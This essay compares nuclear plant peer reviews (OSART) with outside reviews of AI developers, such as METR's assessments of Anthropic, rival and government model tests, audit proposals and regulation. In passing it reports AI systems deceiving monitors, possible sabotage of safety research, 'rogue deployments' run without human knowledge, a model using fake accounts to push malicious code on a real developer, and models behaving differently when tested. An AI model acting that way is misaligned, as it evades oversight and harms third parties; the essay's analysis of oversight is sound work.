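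This objection matters less for an OSART-style review, which examines how people work. Reviewers could ask whether staff report incidents, whether managers act on test results and who can overrule a safety team, without measuring a model's intelligence. But they would see far more of the company's confidential business than an inspector who checks a random rack of chips. Belfield notes that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets. Hatz cites Ding's research on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required a high degree of trust. An AI developer's most qualified peers often work for its competitors, so trade secrets could be a bigger obstacle to OSART-style reviews than the intangibility of software.

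The third criticism is that the IAEA has failed at its own job. Belfield answers that by most assessments it has been remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for violations. Wasil's account of Iran supports both sides. Inspectors confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, and the resulting sanctions led to a deal with extensive inspections. But the United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, which badly weakened the deal, and the IAEA could not prevent this.

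OSART has no sanctions, so this history is only weak evidence against it, and the successes of safeguards are not evidence for it. The weakness of OSART as a model is that an AI company with something to hide could decline a review and face no consequence except perhaps some damage to its reputation.

Hatz also reports the criticism that AI moves too fast for international institutions. This would apply to an AI review modelled on OSART, because governments request OSART missions 18 to 24 months in advance, while Belfield expected a new generation of frontier models every one to two years. A company could therefore replace its leading model between the request and the visit. The findings might still be useful, since management habits probably change more slowly than models, but an AI version would need a much shorter timetable.

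### What governments had agreed by late 2026

The main UN steps concern evidence and discussion. The General Assembly has decided to establish an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the World Internet Conference. Neither is an inspection body. China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

The United States and China went further on emergencies. They held talks on AI in September 2026, and officials proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The summit that followed in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a communication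 channel for AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the dialogue's purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

The incident channel resembles the IAEA's emergency work more than its inspections or safety reviews. The comparison is imperfect, because the nuclear convention on early notification legally requires states to report accidents that could affect other countries. The announced terms of the US–China arrangements do not provide for either country's experts to visit the other's AI developers, so each government would have to rely on what the other knew about its own companies and chose to share.

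## Outside reviews of AI developers compared with OSART

Some frontier AI developers already invite outsiders to examine their models or safety work. Much of the published record comes from METR, an American nonprofit that has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Government institutes and rival companies have also run tests. None of these reviews follows the OSART model closely.

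### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In its *Risk Report* (2026) for August, Anthropic argued that its Claude models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developers intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". OSART reviewers read documents, but also interview staff and watch them work. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions before publication.

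The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and they doubted that its methods would reliably have detected a higher risk. For example, one benchmark measured how well models could conceal their actions, but it missed tactics that later appeared in real incidents, such as persuading a monitoring system that a harmful operation was legitimate.

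Anthropic's internal report also contained examples of worrying behaviour and of how its monitoring had responded. After reading them, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and that two of the ways a model might sabotage safety research were riskier. Outsiders could read this judgement but not the examples behind it. METR asked Anthropic to publish four of the withheld items. It also recommended that the company attack its whole monitoring system as an adversary would, and add to its list of risks the possibility of AI corrupting the company's own safety decisions.

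METR had seen more a year earlier, for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), when Anthropic supplied internal documents, answered written questions and let the reviewers interview staff. Its access has since grown. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the October review, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". 春夏冬 reports that six METR staff received desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They do not see customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, details of model architecture. Anthropic can no longer stop METR from publishing, but it can still demand redactions in agreed categories and has the final say on what belongs in them. METR may disclose how much access it had.

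Deeper access does not guarantee that the public learns more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers. METR still disagreed publicly with the company in a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the risk in July had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

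METR has sometimes reviewed the same subject twice. METR (2026) assessed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR (2026) also found that a February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and later updated that review. Both second reviews covered changes to a document, whereas an OSART follow-up team returns to the plant.

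METR has come closest to a programme of missions with a pilot involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed how the companies used AI internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and private information about how it monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

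The companies could not veto the public report, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information. METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected which redactions it contested. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Washington had worried about this kind of leniency in nuclear peer review.

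Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is socially too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company cannot revoke. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses significant free access to their models. An OSART team also has no authority over a plant, and the plant or another host body usually pays for the mission. But the IAEA can send reviewers from many countries and does not depend on a handful of companies for its work.

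### Tests by rivals and governments

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some safeguards relaxed. Both published their results under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025). Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse more readily than its own models, while the reasoning model o3 did well. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more often and made more mistakes. The exercise was a form of peer review, but neither company examined how the other was run.

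Governments have also tested models together. The American and British AI safety institutes published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), which covered biological and cyber capabilities, software development and safeguards. They bypassed the model's built-in safeguards in most attempts. They tested OpenAI's o1 in the same way before its release. A wider network of national institutes has run joint exercises, mainly to work out how to make tests comparable across countries and languages.

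Single institutes can also publish uncomfortable results. The UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The institute reported the incident in August, and in October it and Anthropic published separate investigations.

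### A proposed system of audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits more demanding than any of these. Private auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. Several co-authors work at METR and other organisations that already evaluate AI companies, so they know the practical problems but also have an interest in the field's growth.

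The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. The second, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach soon, requires more private information and a broader view of the company. The top two are not yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, which OSART does not attempt. An "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Government purchasing rules and insurers would give developers reasons to take part.

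| | OSART | METR's October review | OpenAI–Anthropic exchange | US–UK institute tests | Brundage and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who invites** | Host government | Anthropic | The two companies, by agreement | Developer, voluntarily | Developer, with pressure from buyers and insurers |
| **Who reviews** | IAEA staff and foreign practitioners | Three METR researchers | The rival's researchers | Staff of two government institutes | Accredited private auditors |
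| **Against what standard** | IAEA standards and proven practice | No agreed standard; the strength of Anthropic's argument | Each company's own tests | The institutes' own tests | Company policies, law and best practice |
| **Access** | Plant, records and staff | Internal risk report | Released models, some safeguards relaxed | Models before release | Models, training, records and staff, depending on the level |
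| **What is published** | Full report after 90 days, unless the host objects | The review, but not all the evidence behind it | Both companies' findings | Joint technical report | A summary or redacted report; the full text goes to the board |
| **Who returns to check** | IAEA team after about 18 months, if invited | No fixed follow-up on each finding | No fixed follow-up | No fixed follow-up | Auditors, through periodic reviews and continuous monitoring |
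| **What follows** | Host decides | Anthropic decides | Each company decides | Developer decides | Possible effects on contracts and insurance |

### Reviewing without an agreed standard

AI reviewers have no equivalent of the IAEA's safety standards. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there is no established method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies also do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify.

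Developers do not even agree on how to measure capability. The limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed on 30 November 2026 would measure it by perplexity, as the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations. Four days later Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text.

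Reviewers of working practices could do much of their work before anyone settles this dispute. METR did not need a common measure of capability to recommend that Anthropic test its own monitoring system by attacking it. OSART recommendations can draw on proven international practice where the IAEA's standards lack detail. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers a shared list of safety commitments that reviewers could use, though Meta declined to sign it.

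Reviewers could not say with the same confidence whether a company's remaining risk was acceptable. METR and Anthropic disagreed about a threshold Anthropic had set for itself. Cotra thinks the field cannot develop standards while it relies on opaque judgement, which makes redactions a bigger problem for AI than for a mature industry. OSART's good practices are meant to be copied, whereas Anthropic withheld evidence from METR's November assessment because other developers might use it.

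### Reviewers from rival companies and countries

Reviews by competitors could expose trade secrets and raise problems under competition law, because rivals that share plans for unreleased products or agree on release dates may be accused of collusion. If an AI programme also copied OSART's ban on reviewers from the host country, everyone reviewing an American company would be a foreigner, and some might come from China.

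An intermediary can avoid many of these problems. In METR's pilot, the four companies gave their information to METR and not to one another. METR wrote a private report for each company and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies in its public report. Anthropic withholds architecture details from METR, partly because evaluators also work with other companies, and has separated the six embedded staff from the rest of METR's work. Reviewers can also come from government institutes, as in the British tests of American models. Recently retired executives, whom the IAEA uses on corporate missions, are another option, although their knowledge would go out of date faster in AI than in nuclear power.

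Intermediaries create a security risk because they hold several companies' secrets in one place. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and that in May they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

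### The pace of new models

An OSART cycle takes 36 to 42 months from the government's request to the follow-up visit, with 18 to 24 months before the mission and about 18 after it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 five months later, on 9 November. An OSART cycle therefore lasts about seven to eight times as long as the gap between those releases.

Much of the delay comes from scheduling, and AI reviewers already work faster. METR's pilot had a one-month assessment window. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, asked Anthropic more than 70 follow-up questions in two months when it reviewed the biological and chemical sections of an earlier risk report, according to 春夏冬. A review can also examine the company instead of a particular model, as corporate OSART missions examine a plant owner's head office. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing governance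 and safety culture periodically, repeating some checks after major releases or incidents, and monitoring fast-changing systems continuously. They warn that some audit conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks.

This works for conclusions about management, but METR's main conclusion in October was about risk. It judged the risk low because the models had limited capabilities, and capabilities change quickly. The review covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July and appeared 14 weeks later, 20 days before Fable 5.2 came out. The advice to test the monitoring system remained useful, but the conclusion about risk needed checking again.

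### Risks in the model itself

OSART teams study how people run a plant and largely assume that its design is sound. Reviewers cannot assume this about a frontier AI model, because its developers do not fully understand how it works. A well-managed company could therefore follow all its procedures and still release a dangerous model.

A model is harder to test if it can recognise a test and behave differently. In its March review, METR worried that this had weakened Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic listed the same problem among the limitations of its August report. XenoSpectrum reports that after the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic and the British institute disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The reason could have been better training or the models' awareness that they were being evaluated.

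OSART reviewers face a milder version of this problem, because plant workers may follow the rules more carefully while a foreign expert is watching, so the reviewers also look at records from before the visit. AI reviewers can similarly look at logs of ordinary use, and METR was more confident in its March verdict because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. AI reviewers can also check how well the company would notice and contain bad behaviour. But a model that behaves well for months may still fail in a new situation, so an operational review would have to accompany technical testing, much as the IAEA reviewed both design and operation at Kozloduy.

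### The regulator behind the review

A national regulator can refuse or withdraw a nuclear plant's licence. The OSART team can be purely advisory because the regulator has the power to enforce safety. AI developers have no closely equivalent regulator, although governments have recently gained more power over them.

The European Union has gone furthest in making oversight of AI developers a legal requirement. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. But a developer does not need a licence to release a model.

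California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must disclose how they use outside evaluators, but the act does not require them to hire any. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Congress has not enacted a comparable federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. One would also put government evaluators inside AI companies.

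Even without such a law, the American government has blocked models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework for testing models, whereas a nuclear regulator works from published licence conditions.

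Voluntary reviews of AI can be useful even where regulation is weak, though weak regulation is a reason to expect less from them. Bulgaria's nuclear regulator needed outside support in 1991, but the IAEA's findings at Kozloduy still led to temporary shutdowns. AI reviewers may also help regulators develop. METR, for example, has a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. In the United States, Anthropic and other companies have signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but each company still negotiates with its reviewers over what they may see and publish.
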